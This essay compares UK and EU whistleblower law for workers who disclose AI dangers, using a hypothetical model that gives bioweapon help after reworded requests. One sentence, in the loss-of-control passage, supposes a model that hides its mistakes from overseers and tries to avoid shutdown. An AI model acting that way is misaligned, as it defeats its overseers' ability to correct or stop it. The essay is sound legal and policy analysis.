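# UK and EU whistleblower law compared for disclosures of AI dangers

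## Whistleblower law and dangers that break no rule

Whistleblower law protects people who report wrongdoing or danger at work from punishment by their employers. In Great Britain the main statute is the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* (the UK Act), whose rules are in Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996. In the European Union it is Directive (EU) 2019/1937 on the protection of persons who report breaches of Union law (the Directive), which each member state implements through its own national law. The two overlap considerably on matters such as fraud, pollution and unsafe products. An important difference for artificial intelligence is that the UK Act protects a worker who discloses a danger to somebody's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a rule, while the Directive protects reports of breaches of Union law. Since 2 August 2026 those include breaches of Regulation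 (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (the AI Act).

To illustrate the difference, suppose a safety researcher works for a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. While testing a new model before release, she finds that, after some rewording of the request, it gives a beginner usable help with making a biological weapon. Her managers read her report, disagree with her about how much the model adds to what a determined person could find anyway, and release it on schedule. Assume that no statute forbids the release. She wants to take her test results to a public authority, and wants to know whether the company may sack her for doing so.

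If the law protects reports of danger, the dispute will be about what the tests showed and whether the whistleblower had good reason to think the results pointed to a risk to people. If the law protects only reports of illegality, she also needs a rule that she had reason to think the company was breaking. There is no such rule in this case, so even excellent evidence of danger would not protect her.

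*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, considers the kind of case that worries AI safety researchers most, in which a company deploys a model after internal tests have shown that it can help someone make bioweapons. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of violations of any federal, state or local law or regulation. LawAI calls it "quite strong", but it would not protect an employee who reported this danger unless the company had broken a law. Illinois law would, because it protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety.

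The gap would probably matter more often in AI than in older industries, where decades of accidents have led to extensive regulation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the request of California's governor, that a developer can release a model without following its own safety policy, and so take a clear risk, without breaking any existing law. A legislature can close such a gap by turning the safety policy into a legal duty, as the AI Act does in part, but it must first foresee the danger.

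There are arguments against protecting disclosures of dangers that break no rule. A worker and an employer can both look up a rule, but they can argue for months about whether a model's capability is dangerous, because the answer depends on what a malicious user could already do without the model. LawAI also worries that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's employee to obtain the rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Publicity about a dangerous capability could help malicious people reproduce it. These objections seem strong against public disclosure but fairly weak against a confidential report to a regulator, which keeps the information secret and can assess the danger itself.

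A law that covers danger still needs a threshold, and drafters can set it very high. LawAI criticised SB 53, when it was still a bill in the California legislature, for covering only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people or causing at least a billion dollars of damage, and only if the harm came about in one of four listed ways. The bill probably would not have covered a model that gave expert guidance on conventional explosives. The UK Act, by contrast, covers dangers to the health or safety of "any individual".

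### What the protection does

Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report misconduct or other wrongdoing within an organisation. The UK Act follows that pattern. A worker who makes a protected disclosure (the right kind of information, given to a permitted recipient) has the right not to suffer any "detriment" from the employer for making it. If the employer dismisses an employee mainly for that reason, the dismissal is automatically unfair. Workers enforce these rights by bringing a claim in an employment tribunal, so the Act mostly holds employers to account after they retaliate and cannot stop a manager from sacking a researcher in the first place.

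The danger also remains. If the researcher wins her case outright, she gets compensation or her job back, but the model stays on sale. The UK Act as passed in 1998 puts no duty on the employer, or on any regulator, to look into what she reported. *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998*, an open letter that the British whistleblowing charity Protect drafted with other campaigners in 2025, asks Parliament for that duty and notes that the House of Lords had added one to the Employment Rights Bill by a cross-party amendment. Protect estimates that failure to act on whistleblowers' concerns cost the taxpayer at least £426 million across three scandals, including the Post Office's wrongful pursuit of its branch managers over faulty accounting software. That is a campaigner's figure, but the complaint behind it is fair, because a worker can speak up and keep her job without changing anything.

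The Directive goes somewhat further. Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, explain in a guide for people inside AI companies that both companies and public authorities must follow up reports diligently, and that the whistleblower should normally hear back within three months. The duty to follow up does not require them to agree with the report or to withdraw a model.

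A whistleblower law has to define who may disclose information, what they may disclose, and to whom. The researcher is protected only if she meets all three conditions. She can lose protection by giving the right kind of information to the wrong recipient, as well as by disclosing the wrong kind.

Under the UK Act, the conditions for protection depend on who receives the disclosure. A whistleblower qualifies most easily by telling the employer. The conditions are stricter for telling a "prescribed person", which is a regulator or other body that the government has listed for particular subjects. Lord Borrie, who took the bill through the House of Lords, called disclosure to a regulator "something of a halfway house" (Hansard, 1998). The conditions are stricter still for telling anyone else, including newspapers. Koivula and Koch write that the EU Directive lets a whistleblower choose freely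 between the company's internal channel and a public authority, or use both at once, but protects public disclosure only in certain circumstances.

The Directive protects more kinds of people than the UK Act. The Act protects "workers", which includes agency staff and some trainees, but Lord Borrie told the Lords that it did not cover the genuinely self-employed. The Directive protects anyone who obtained the information through work, and Koivula and Koch's list includes self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, suppliers and people who have already left. This could matter for AI, because developers bring in outside specialists to attack their models before release. A freelance tester who found what the researcher found might have information that qualifies under the UK Act but a contract that does not make her a worker. The Directive could cover her as a freelancer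 but not cover the information she found.

### Where the two laws came from

The UK Act is broad largely because of a series of disasters in the late 1980s. On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's page on the case, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015). In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform off Scotland killed 167 people. When the Labour MP Tony Wright introduced an early whistleblowing bill in 1995, he told the Commons that the ferry disaster could have been prevented if managers had taken employees' concerns about the safety of the bow doors seriously. According to Hansard, he also quoted the Piper Alpha inquiry, which found that workers did not want to risk their jobs by "raising a safety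 issue that might embarrass management".

Campaigners usually also cite the Clapham Junction rail crash of 12 December 1988, though it fits their case less closely. The crash killed 35 people and injured 484, according to RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo, 15 August 2017* (2018). The inquiry found that a wire that should have been removed two weeks earlier had moved during later work and sent false messages to the signalling. Routine checks should have caught the fault, but nobody made them, as the transport secretary told MPs in Hansard (1989). According to Protect's *1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster*, drivers had noticed an anomaly in the new signals but had not stopped to report it. Failing to stop a train is quite different from staying silent for fear of dismissal, so a law against retaliation might have done little to protect the passengers.

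In 1998 Lord Borrie grouped all of these with financial scandals such as the collapse of the banks BCCI and Barings. He said the official reports had all revealed that staff were well aware of the risk but were too scared to raise it, or raised it in the wrong way or with the wrong person. A deckhand or an oil worker in that position knows that something is unsafe, but it may take a public inquiry to settle whether it is also unlawful. A statute written with those people in mind therefore had good reason to list danger to health or safety as a separate ground, alongside crime and breach of legal duty.

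The law took three attempts. The charity Public Concern at Work, now Protect, drafted Wright's bill with the Campaign for Freedom of Information, but it was a type of bill that could do little more than draw attention to the subject. Another MP, Don Touhig, introduced a revised version the following year, which the Conservative government declined to support. After the 1997 election, the new Labour government backed a third bill, from the Conservative MP Richard Shepherd. Protect's *Background*, the charity's own history, dates Royal Assent to 2 July 1998 and the Act's start to 2 July 1999. The main employers' body and the Trades Union Congress both supported the Act, which is perhaps easier to understand given how firmly it steers workers towards telling their employer first.

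When the European Commission proposed the Directive in April 2018, it cited a different set of scandals: LuxLeaks (leaked Luxembourg tax rulings for multinational companies), the Panama Papers (a law firm's files on offshore companies), Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, and Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns. The Commission's main argument was that EU rules go unenforced when people who see breaches keep quiet. The EU can also legislate only where its treaties give it power to, so the Directive covers a list of areas of Union law, including financial services, product safety, public health and data protection. Protection for reports of danger that involve no breach of law would have fitted poorly with that design.

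LuxLeaks shows that it can be hard to tell lawful conduct from unlawful conduct. Luxembourg's tax authorities had approved the tax arrangements, and Luxembourg prosecuted the people who leaked them. The Directive applies only where there is a covered rule, though it includes conduct that defeats the rule's purpose as well as conduct that breaks it.

The UK never had to implement the Directive. EU governments had until December 2021 to pass national laws giving effect to it. The UK had left the EU in January 2020, and the transition period during which EU law still applied to it ended that December, a year before the deadline. Koivula and Koch report that all member states had adopted laws by July 2025, though in 2024 the Commission still found faults in several of these laws, including in the range of breaches they covered and their measures against retaliation.

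### Whom each law reaches

Most of the people who work on frontier models are in California, as LawAI points out, and neither law will usually help them. But AI developers also have substantial offices in Europe. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where it was founded in 2010. In June 2023, OpenAI chose London for its first office outside the United States. It announced a Dublin office that September and a Paris office in October 2024, and added one in Munich in 2025. Anthropic has offices in London and Dublin, and in November 2025 it announced offices in Paris and Munich. The French developer Mistral AI has its headquarters in Paris.

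| Developer | Offices in Great Britain | Offices in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | London (headquarters) | Paris |
| OpenAI | London | Dublin, Paris, Munich |
| Anthropic | London | Dublin; Paris and Munich announced in November 2025 |
| Mistral AI | London | Paris (headquarters) |

An office's location is weak evidence of what work is done there. A branch that opens with sales and policy staff may not employ anyone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, and companies move teams around. But a salesperson or a lawyer can also come across a worrying test result, and UK and EU law both protect people based on their working relationship, whatever their job title.

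Location alone does not decide whether a worker is protected. The UK Act originally excluded people who ordinarily worked outside Great Britain. Parliament repealed that exclusion in 1999, and tribunals now consider how closely a job is connected with Great Britain, so a London contract helps but a posting abroad can complicate a claim. Koivula and Koch read the Directive as protecting people of any citizenship who work outside the EU under an EU employment contract, or who work inside the EU under a non-EU contract and report a breach of EU law.

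The researcher's protection in the invented case therefore depends a good deal on which office hired her. In London she can rely on the danger itself. In Paris or Dublin, the Directive would require her to connect the same test result to a breach of Union law, unless national law gives broader protection, as the Directive allows.

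## United Kingdom: disclosures that health or safety is endangered

In London, the researcher's claim would depend first on section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which defines what information qualifies. The official text, *Part IVA Protected disclosures*, requires her to disclose information and to reasonably believe both that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information "tends to show" at least one of a list of matters. *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026), a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives the current list: a criminal offence, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, sexual harassment, and the deliberate concealment of information about any of these. Parliament added sexual harassment in April 2026, and the other six date from 1998.

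### Danger without a broken rule

The most useful ground for disclosures about AI is section 43B(1)(d), the danger ground, which applies where anybody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". It does not mention a crime, a duty or a person who causes the danger. The legal-duty ground, section 43B(1)(b), requires that a person has failed, is failing or is likely to fail to comply with a legal obligation "to which he is subject", so the worker needs both a rule and somebody bound by it. If the danger ground also required a broken rule, it would add almost nothing to the legal-duty ground, which already covers unlawful dangers.

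Later provisions of the Act call the matter that the worker discloses "the relevant failure". Section 43B(5) defines that phrase as any matter on the list, so it includes a danger that is nobody's fault, although an employer could argue that "failure" implies some wrongdoing. This reading has some support from the Court of Appeal's description of the law's purpose in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), a case about whether job applicants can claim. Protect quotes the judges as saying that the law lets people disclose information about "wrongdoing, or threats to health and safety or the environment". That wording lists threats to safety separately from wrongdoing, but the court was not deciding what the danger ground means.

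Workers have already used the danger ground for matters unrelated to ferries or oil platforms, such as sexual harassment. Before April 2026, a worker who reported sexual harassment had to fit the report under an existing category such as danger to health and safety, according to the government guidance *Your Whistleblowing Protections*.

The legal-duty ground is weaker for AI because Britain has few rules written for AI developers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". A worker would have to rely on general law. The best candidate is probably section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to run their businesses, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing people they do not employ to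 health or safety risks. No court seems to have decided whether releasing an AI model can breach that duty.

Breaching a company's own safety policy does not by itself breach a legal obligation. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016), a broker objected that her managing director was dealing with clients through her account without saying who he was. The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) held that conduct can be immoral, undesirable or contrary to guidance without breaching a legal obligation. An employment tribunal has to identify the obligation that the worker had in mind. An evaluator whose employer skips a test that it publicly promised to run may therefore struggle under the legal-duty ground, unless a statute or contract makes the promise binding. Under the danger ground, she can instead describe how the untested model might harm people.

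The concealment ground, section 43B(1)(f), also does not require illegality. It covers the deliberate concealment of information tending to show any other matter on the list, including danger. If a developer withholds alarming results from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models by voluntary agreement, it may have broken no law, but an employee could still disclose that it hid evidence of a danger. However, the concealment must be deliberate, so managers who leave out a test because they honestly think it was faulty can say that they concealed nothing. The danger ground does not raise this question of motive, so a worker with evidence for both grounds would do well to rely on both.

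### Information, belief and the public interest

The leading case on "information" is *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2018. Kilraine managed education projects for the council. She complained in a letter that colleagues had repeatedly behaved inappropriately towards her and sidelined her, and in a later email that her manager had not supported her over a child-safeguarding concern at a school. She lost because neither message contained enough facts. After an earlier case, some tribunals had sorted statements into "information", which counted, and "allegations", which did not. The Court of Appeal rejected that division because a statement can be both. It asked whether the statement had enough factual content, and was specific enough, to be capable of tending to show a matter on the list.

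In the standard example, a hospital nurse who tells managers only that they are breaching health and safety requirements has probably not disclosed information. She does disclose information if she says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that needles were lying around yesterday. The vague complaint can also count if the context supplies the missing facts, as when she makes it while pointing at the needles.

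An AI evaluator who writes that a model "isn't safe to release" takes the same risk as the nurse with the vague complaint. She would be much safer writing that, say, 12 of 40 testers with no training in biology got usable instructions for growing a pathogen, and attaching the transcripts. Under section 43L(3), telling her managers about results they have already seen still counts as disclosure if it brings the matter to their attention.

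A disclosure can be protected even if the worker's belief turns out to be wrong. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (Court of Appeal, 2007), students told Babula, a lecturer, that his predecessor had separated Muslim students from the rest of the class and told them he wished for an attack like that of 11 September 2001 in London. Babula reported this, believing that the man had committed the offence of inciting racial hatred. But the remarks concerned religion, and inciting religious hatred was not yet a crime. The court let Babula's claim go ahead, holding that a belief can be reasonable even if it is mistaken about the facts or the law. By the same reasoning, an evaluator would keep her protection if laboratory work later showed that the model's instructions did not work, provided that her belief was reasonable when she made the disclosure.

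Whether a belief is reasonable depends on who holds it. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (EAT, 2011), a case about a hospital doctor who had raised concerns about colleagues, the EAT said that tribunals should consider what someone in the worker's position, with the worker's inside knowledge, would reasonably believe. It gave the example of a healthy young man who dies during a routine operation. A lay observer might reasonably conclude that somebody had been negligent, but an experienced surgeon who knew the risks of the procedure and what had happened during it might have no reasonable basis for thinking so.

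*Korashi* could help or hurt an AI evaluator. Her expertise gives her opinion weight, but a tribunal can also expect her to know the usual reasons for doubting such tests. It could ask whether she compared the model's help with what a search engine gives, and whether the testers did any laboratory work or only answered written questions. An office manager who saw the same results on a shared drive could probably be forgiven for not checking these things. If the company's own experts disagree with the evaluator, that does not settle the case, because two competent people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same tests. AI researchers disagree so much about risk that a stricter rule would leave very few of them protected.

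Section 43B had no public-interest requirement when the UK Parliament passed it in 1998. In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2001), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a worker could rely on a breach of his own employment contract as a breach of a legal obligation, which opened the Act to private disputes. Parliament added the public-interest test in 2013 to exclude them.

The main case on the new test, *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (Court of Appeal, 2017), shows that it is fairly easy to meet. Nurmohamed, a manager at an estate agency, said that the firm was manipulating its accounts to reduce the commission paid to him and about 100 other senior managers. The court upheld a finding that he reasonably believed his disclosure was in the public interest, although no customer or member of the public had lost anything. It also said that the public interest need not be the worker's main motive. Tribunals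 now consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, which of their interests it affects and how seriously, and who the alleged wrongdoer is.

A disclosure about a model that might help someone kill large numbers of people should pass the test easily. National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status* reports the government's view that parties rarely dispute the point in practice. An evaluator could still have trouble meeting the test if her emails are mostly about her removal from a project and mention the model's behaviour only in passing.

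### How likely the danger must be

The hardest word in the danger ground is "likely", for which the usual authority is *Kraus v Penside* (EAT, 2003). Kraus, who was advising a company on redundancies, warned that carrying out its plans could breach employment law. The EAT held that the information had to tend to show, in the worker's reasonable belief, that a breach was more probable than not. A possibility or risk of a breach was not enough. In *Babula*, the Court of Appeal overruled the decision's requirement that the legal obligation exist in fact, but left its reading of "likely" in place.

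Suppose an evaluator in London concludes from her tests that a new model has a 5% chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack within a year of its release. If *Kraus* requires an attack to be more probable than not, she falls far short. So would almost anyone who warned of a catastrophe, because even a ferry that sails with its bow doors open may reach port on most trips.

Her best reply is that the statute requires a likelihood that somebody will be "endangered", and people can be in danger without being likely to come to harm. A man forced to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers will probably survive, but he is in danger. *Kraus* was about the legal-duty ground, where the future event is a failure to comply with the law. Applied to the danger ground, the same test would require that the release will more probably than not put people in danger. It would be met if the company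 has fixed a release date and the model helps attackers. After the release she may not need to rely on the word "likely", because she can say that the model is endangering people now.

The employer also has decent arguments. If a small chance of harm always amounts to danger, the word "likely" adds very little, and a worker could make a qualifying disclosure about the ordinary risks of almost any car or medicine. The employer could also point to section 100(1)(c) of the same Act, a separate protection for some employees who raise safety concerns, which covers circumstances "harmful or potentially harmful to health or safety". Parliament could have written "potentially harmful" in section 43B too, but chose different words. The risk to any one person is also tiny. If the attack would kill 1,000 people in a country of 69 million, a 5% chance of it gives each resident a risk of about one in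 1.4 million.

The last objection seems the weakest. The words "any individual" do not require the worker to name a victim, and a bomb in a station endangers people even though nobody knows who will walk past. The point about section 100 is stronger, but "endangered" arguably already includes potential harm. The worry about cars and medicines is serious, but a tribunal could deal with it by using the ordinary meaning of danger, which depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how probable it is. Most people would call a 5% chance of mass death dangerous, but not a 5% chance of a bruise.

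The figure itself is also a problem, because 5% can describe quite different situations. If we ignore attacks that would have happened without the model, the chance of an attack is the chance that the model gives attackers real help, multiplied by the chance of an attack if it does. All three rows below produce 5%.

| Chance that the model gives real help | Chance of an attack if it does | Overall chance of an attack | Is danger more probable than not? |
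| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 60% | About 8% | 5% | Yes, narrowly |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | Doubtful |

In the top row the evaluator knows the model is dangerous but is unsure whether anyone will misuse it. In the bottom row she thinks the model is probably harmless, but that it would be disastrous if she were wrong. *Kraus* is a much bigger obstacle in the bottom row, because she herself puts the chance that the release endangers nobody at 95%. She could still argue that danger depends on what people know at the time. If 20 people each ate from a different jar, and one jar contained poison but nobody knew which, most people would say that all 20 were in danger, including the 19 who turned out to be fine.

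The reading of "likely" in *Kraus* may not be final. In *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), the House of Lords read "likely" in disability discrimination law as "could well happen", a lower standard than more probable than not. But that law has a different purpose, and a 5% probability might fail even the lower standard. An amendment proposed in the House of Lords in July 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025), would have changed the wording to cover a circumstance that "has occurred, is occurring or may occur". An evaluator with a 5% estimate could have met that test easily, but the list in force in 2026 still has "likely".

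On the statute's wording, the evaluator probably has the stronger case if she reasonably believes that the model more probably than not gives attackers real help. But no tribunal appears to have ruled on the danger ground in a case about an AI model's capabilities. The outcome may depend heavily on how she writes her report. If she reports only a 5% chance of an attack, the employer will cite *Kraus*. She would do better to explain what the model can do, who could use it and how badly people could be hurt, and to give the 5% as her estimate of how often such a danger would end in an attack.

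### Foreign failures and disclosures that are crimes

Under section 43B(2), the failure can happen in the UK or elsewhere, and any country's law can apply to it. A London employee of an American developer can therefore disclose a danger from a model that the company trained in Texas and sells only in Asia. The people in danger can be anywhere. The rule does not widen who can claim, so it does not help her colleagues in California who have no working connection with Great Britain.

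Section 43B(2) also strengthens the legal-duty ground by allowing the obligation to come from foreign law, including the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, which became law in 2025 after the criticisms of the bill described above. If the Londoner reasonably believes her employer is breaking the AI Act in the way it supplies a model to customers in France, her information can qualify in a British tribunal even though Parliament has passed no similar law. Under *Babula*, it can qualify even if the AI Act turns out not to apply to that model. Where a foreign rule exists, this partly makes up for the shortage of British ones.

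Under section 43B(3), a disclosure does not qualify for protection if the worker "commits an offence by making it". The most important offences are in the Official Secrets Act 1989, which mainly binds government employees and contractors. Members of the intelligence services, and people the government has formally notified that they are subject to the same rule, commit an offence if they disclose anything about security or intelligence without authority. For other officials and contractors, a disclosure about security, defence or international relations is generally an offence only if it is damaging. The Act has no public-interest defence, as the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Shayler* (2002).

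This exclusion is unlikely to affect most staff at private AI companies, but it could affect AISI's evaluators, who work for the government, and employees of developers with defence or intelligence contracts. These people may see the most serious evidence about a model, such as a classified assessment of how it could help a hostile state. They can still report through authorised official channels without committing an offence, but they have few other ways to report if those channels fail.

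Government employment alone does not remove protection. The *Public Office Accountability Report Stage Briefing* (2026) describes a Foreign Office official named Stewart, who went to the BBC because she did not trust her department to investigate her concerns and had nowhere to take them outside the civil service. An employment tribunal found that the Foreign Office had unlawfully removed her security clearance and unfairly dismissed her. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has recommended an independent commissioner with broad powers to investigate whistleblowers' concerns about defence and national security. Such a commissioner would be an obvious person for an AISI evaluator to approach.

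The exclusion applies only to an offence committed by making the disclosure, so a worker who broke a rule in obtaining a document does not automatically lose protection for disclosing it. Breaking a confidentiality clause in a contract is normally not a crime. However, AI workers can commit an offence by disclosing logs of users' conversations with a chatbot, which contain a lot of personal data. Under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, it can be an offence to knowingly disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. The offence has a public-interest defence, but an evaluator would be wise to remove names before sending logs to anyone.

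A separate rule, section 43B(4), stops lawyers from relying on privileged information they received because someone was seeking legal advice. If an in-house lawyer learns of a dangerous test result only because managers asked her about their liability, her disclosure of it may therefore not qualify, although a disclosure by the evaluator who ran the test would.

### Dangers that fit the list badly

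The danger ground can cover many harms from AI. "Health" is not limited to physical injury, so a worker who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm among vulnerable users has a fairly straightforward case. Other dangers are harder to bring within this ground.

A threat to national security does not always directly endanger health or safety. If a foreign government steals the weights of a powerful model, the theft itself injures nobody. An employee who reports weak security therefore has to explain how the thief could use the model to hurt people, or argue that the poor security breaches a legal duty. Some attacks on infrastructure raise the same problem. A cyberattack that cuts power to hospitals plainly endangers health, but one that stops card payments for a day mostly costs money.

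For cyberattacks and fraud, the criminal-offence ground may work better. Section 43B(1)(a) covers information tending to show that a criminal offence "is likely to be committed" and does not restrict who commits it, so the offender could be a customer or a stranger. If a developer is about to release a model that writes working attack software for anyone who asks, it seems more probable than not that somebody will use it to commit a crime. That would satisfy even the strict reading in *Kraus*. The argument fails for the mass-casualty attack in the 5% example, because the evaluator thinks that crime improbable.

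Loss of control is a harder case. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports a warning from the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI is advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes from its overseers and tries to avoid being switched off. She may think this extremely serious, but there are many steps between those results and an injured person, and experts disagree about most of them. She could argue, as in the 5% example, that uncertain harm can still be danger, but her case would probably fall in the bottom row of the table, where that argument is weakest.

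Economic and political harms mostly fall outside the danger ground. A company might learn that its model could put a large part of the workforce out of a job, or that it can shift voters' opinions on a large scale. Even if the public would want to know, the list does not cover a disclosure of either finding unless the worker can point to a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a risk to somebody's health.

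The government is now asking whether the list is adequate. In April 2026 it announced that it would consult on the whistleblowing rules that summer, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026). The consultation, Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), opened on 12 October and closes on 8 January 2027. It asks whether the existing categories of wrongdoing can cover risks from AI to public safety, national security, and the security and resilience of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). According to Stephenson Harwood, the government links these risks to increasingly capable frontier models.

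The danger ground already covers most risks to public safety, so the other two would be more useful additions. *Whistleblowing* (2026), by the law firm Howard Kennedy, calls the existing categories "already broad" but notes that the consultation identifies AI risks as something the list might need to mention specifically. One reason to leave the list alone is that a new item for AI could encourage employers to argue that the older items do not cover AI, when at present they cover a danger from any source. Parliament could avoid this by stating that the new item does not narrow the others. A specific mention would help workers decide whether to speak up, since few will have read *Kraus* or want to depend on a legal argument about the word "endangered".

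As these firms describe it, the AI question concerns kinds of harm, not how probable the harm must be. If Parliament added critical infrastructure to the list and kept the word "likely", an evaluator who saw a 5% chance of a national blackout could be worse off than one who saw a 5% chance of a mass-casualty attack. A new item might follow the current environmental ground and cover infrastructure that "is likely to be damaged". The damage itself would then have to be likely, so the evaluator who saw the blackout risk could no longer argue that danger is enough. Parliament would do better to write "endangered" or "put at risk".

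None of this has changed the law yet. In *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), published on 3 December, Littler Mendelson expects the government to respond in 2027. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in the UK's AI safeguards. It also wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such a bill would create legal duties for AI developers, which would strengthen the legal-duty ground even if Parliament did not amend section 43B.

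## European Union: reports limited to breaches of Union law

In an EU office, the researcher would first have to find a rule that the release breaks and that the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers.

### From policy area to breach

Article 2(1) covers breaches of EU rules in ten policy areas: public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and privacy together with the security of computer networks. It also covers breaches that harm the EU's finances and breaches relating to the internal market, such as cartels, unlawful State aid and some kinds of corporate tax avoidance.

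For the ten policy areas, the breach must also fall within a Union act listed in the Annex. The Council of the European Union (2019) described the list as exhaustive in its note on the final compromise. The list includes rules on keeping wild animals in zoos and on selling timber, so a zookeeper who reports unlawful enclosures can be protected. The 2019 list did not mention AI, but Article 87 of the AI Act has since extended the Directive to breaches of that Act. When the EU amends or replaces a listed act, the Annex's reference applies to the new version. For example, the reference to the 2001 general product safety directive now applies to the regulation that replaced it in December 2024.

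Product safety is probably the closest of the older areas to the researcher's case. The general rules require companies to sell only safe products to consumers, and a chatbot might count as a product, although lawyers could dispute whether that includes software. But the rules mainly protect the people who use a product, so they fit badly when the danger is that a user will attack strangers. The Annex also lists the EU's rules on explosives precursors, the chemicals used to make homemade bombs. Those rules restrict the supply of the chemicals, so a model that explains how to turn them into a bomb does not obviously break the rules.

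The EU Whistleblower Directive does not protect a report of a danger, however grave, if no covered rule applies. An employee who reports that a model unlawfully reveals customers' home addresses can rely on a breach of data protection law, but the researcher whose model might help somebody kill thousands of people has no comparable breach to rely on.

A whistleblower might instead rely on Article 2(1)(c), which covers breaches relating to the internal market. This provision does not depend on the Annex, and the word "including" before its examples suggests that they are not exhaustive. It could arguably cover any EU rule that harmonises national laws for the sake of trade. However, the whistleblower would still need a rule that the company had broken.

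Article 5(2) is less restrictive about evidence. It covers reasonable suspicions as well as proof, and breaches that have occurred or are "very likely to occur". According to the preamble, the worker does not need positive evidence, but protection should not extend to unsubstantiated rumours or information that is already fully public.

The EU's "very likely" applies to the breach rather than the harm, although it sounds stricter than the UK's "likely". If an EU rule requires a developer to assess a model's risks before release, and the developer releases it without doing so, the breach is certain even if the chance of an attack is 5% or 0.5%. A worker who can rely on such a rule need not argue about *Kraus* or the meaning of "endangered". This is an advantage only over the UK Act's danger ground, because a worker in London could use the same EU rule under the Act's legal-duty ground.

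In other respects Article 5(2) is narrower than the UK Act. The breach has to be in the worker's own organisation, or in another she has dealt with through work. A British worker can report that an anonymous user will probably use the model to commit a crime, but the Directive does not cover such a report. The Directive also covers attempts to conceal a breach, while the UK Act covers deliberate concealment of a danger.

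### Why the EU requires a breach

The Directive's preamble begins by observing that people at work are often the first to know about "threats or harm to the public interest", which describes the researcher well. But the Directive is a tool for enforcing Union law, so an authority has nothing to enforce if a danger breaks no rule. The EU legislature chose areas where it thought enforcement was weak, insiders were keeping quiet and breaches could do serious harm.

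The EU's limited powers were another reason to restrict the directive to breaches of Union law. Its preamble cites twelve treaty articles as the legal basis, including those on transport, the environment, consumer protection and data protection, but none gives the EU a general power to protect people from danger. The broadest, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works.

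This explains only part of the result. The treaties let the EU legislate on health and safety at work, but according to the Council's note, the negotiators left the protection of workers out of the Directive and put it in the review clause. An older directive, 89/391/EEC, already protects workers who ask their employer to deal with hazards, but it concerns hazards to the workers themselves, so it would not help someone worried about danger to the public.

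Another argument is that those with duties under the Directive can reasonably ask for certainty about which reports trigger them. Companies with 50 or more workers must run a reporting channel. Public authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, and must follow it up and reply to the whistleblower. Member states must penalise retaliation. The German government made a similar point about certainty in its bill to implement the Directive, published by the Bundestag, arguing that clear rules on protection would also help the companies and authorities that handle reports.

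One objection to this limit is that the worker has to do the legal classification. To find out whether the Directive covers her, a biologist or software engineer has to search dozens of Union acts, check which ones the EU has replaced, and decide whether an AI model falls within any of them. She may have to do this while afraid of losing her job, and possibly without telling anyone what she has found.

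The EESC, an advisory body that represents employers, unions and civil society, drew on surveys and discussions in five countries for its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*. Many of the people consulted thought the scope too narrow, especially on workplace matters, and the committee warned that limiting protection to particular areas of EU law may create uncertainty and discourage reporting. NEIWA (2026), a network of the authorities that deal with whistleblowers, also wants the EU to close gaps in the Directive, including limits in its scope. These authorities would have to handle the extra reports, so their support for change counts against the argument from certainty.

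### Mistakes about scope

Article 6(1) of the Directive addresses this objection. A worker qualifies for protection if she had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported, that her information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. According to the preamble, she keeps this protection if she makes an honest mistake, and her motives are irrelevant. The preamble also extends protection to reports of conduct that she has reasonable grounds to consider a breach. She can therefore be wrong about the law as well as the facts and still be protected, much as Babula could be in Britain.

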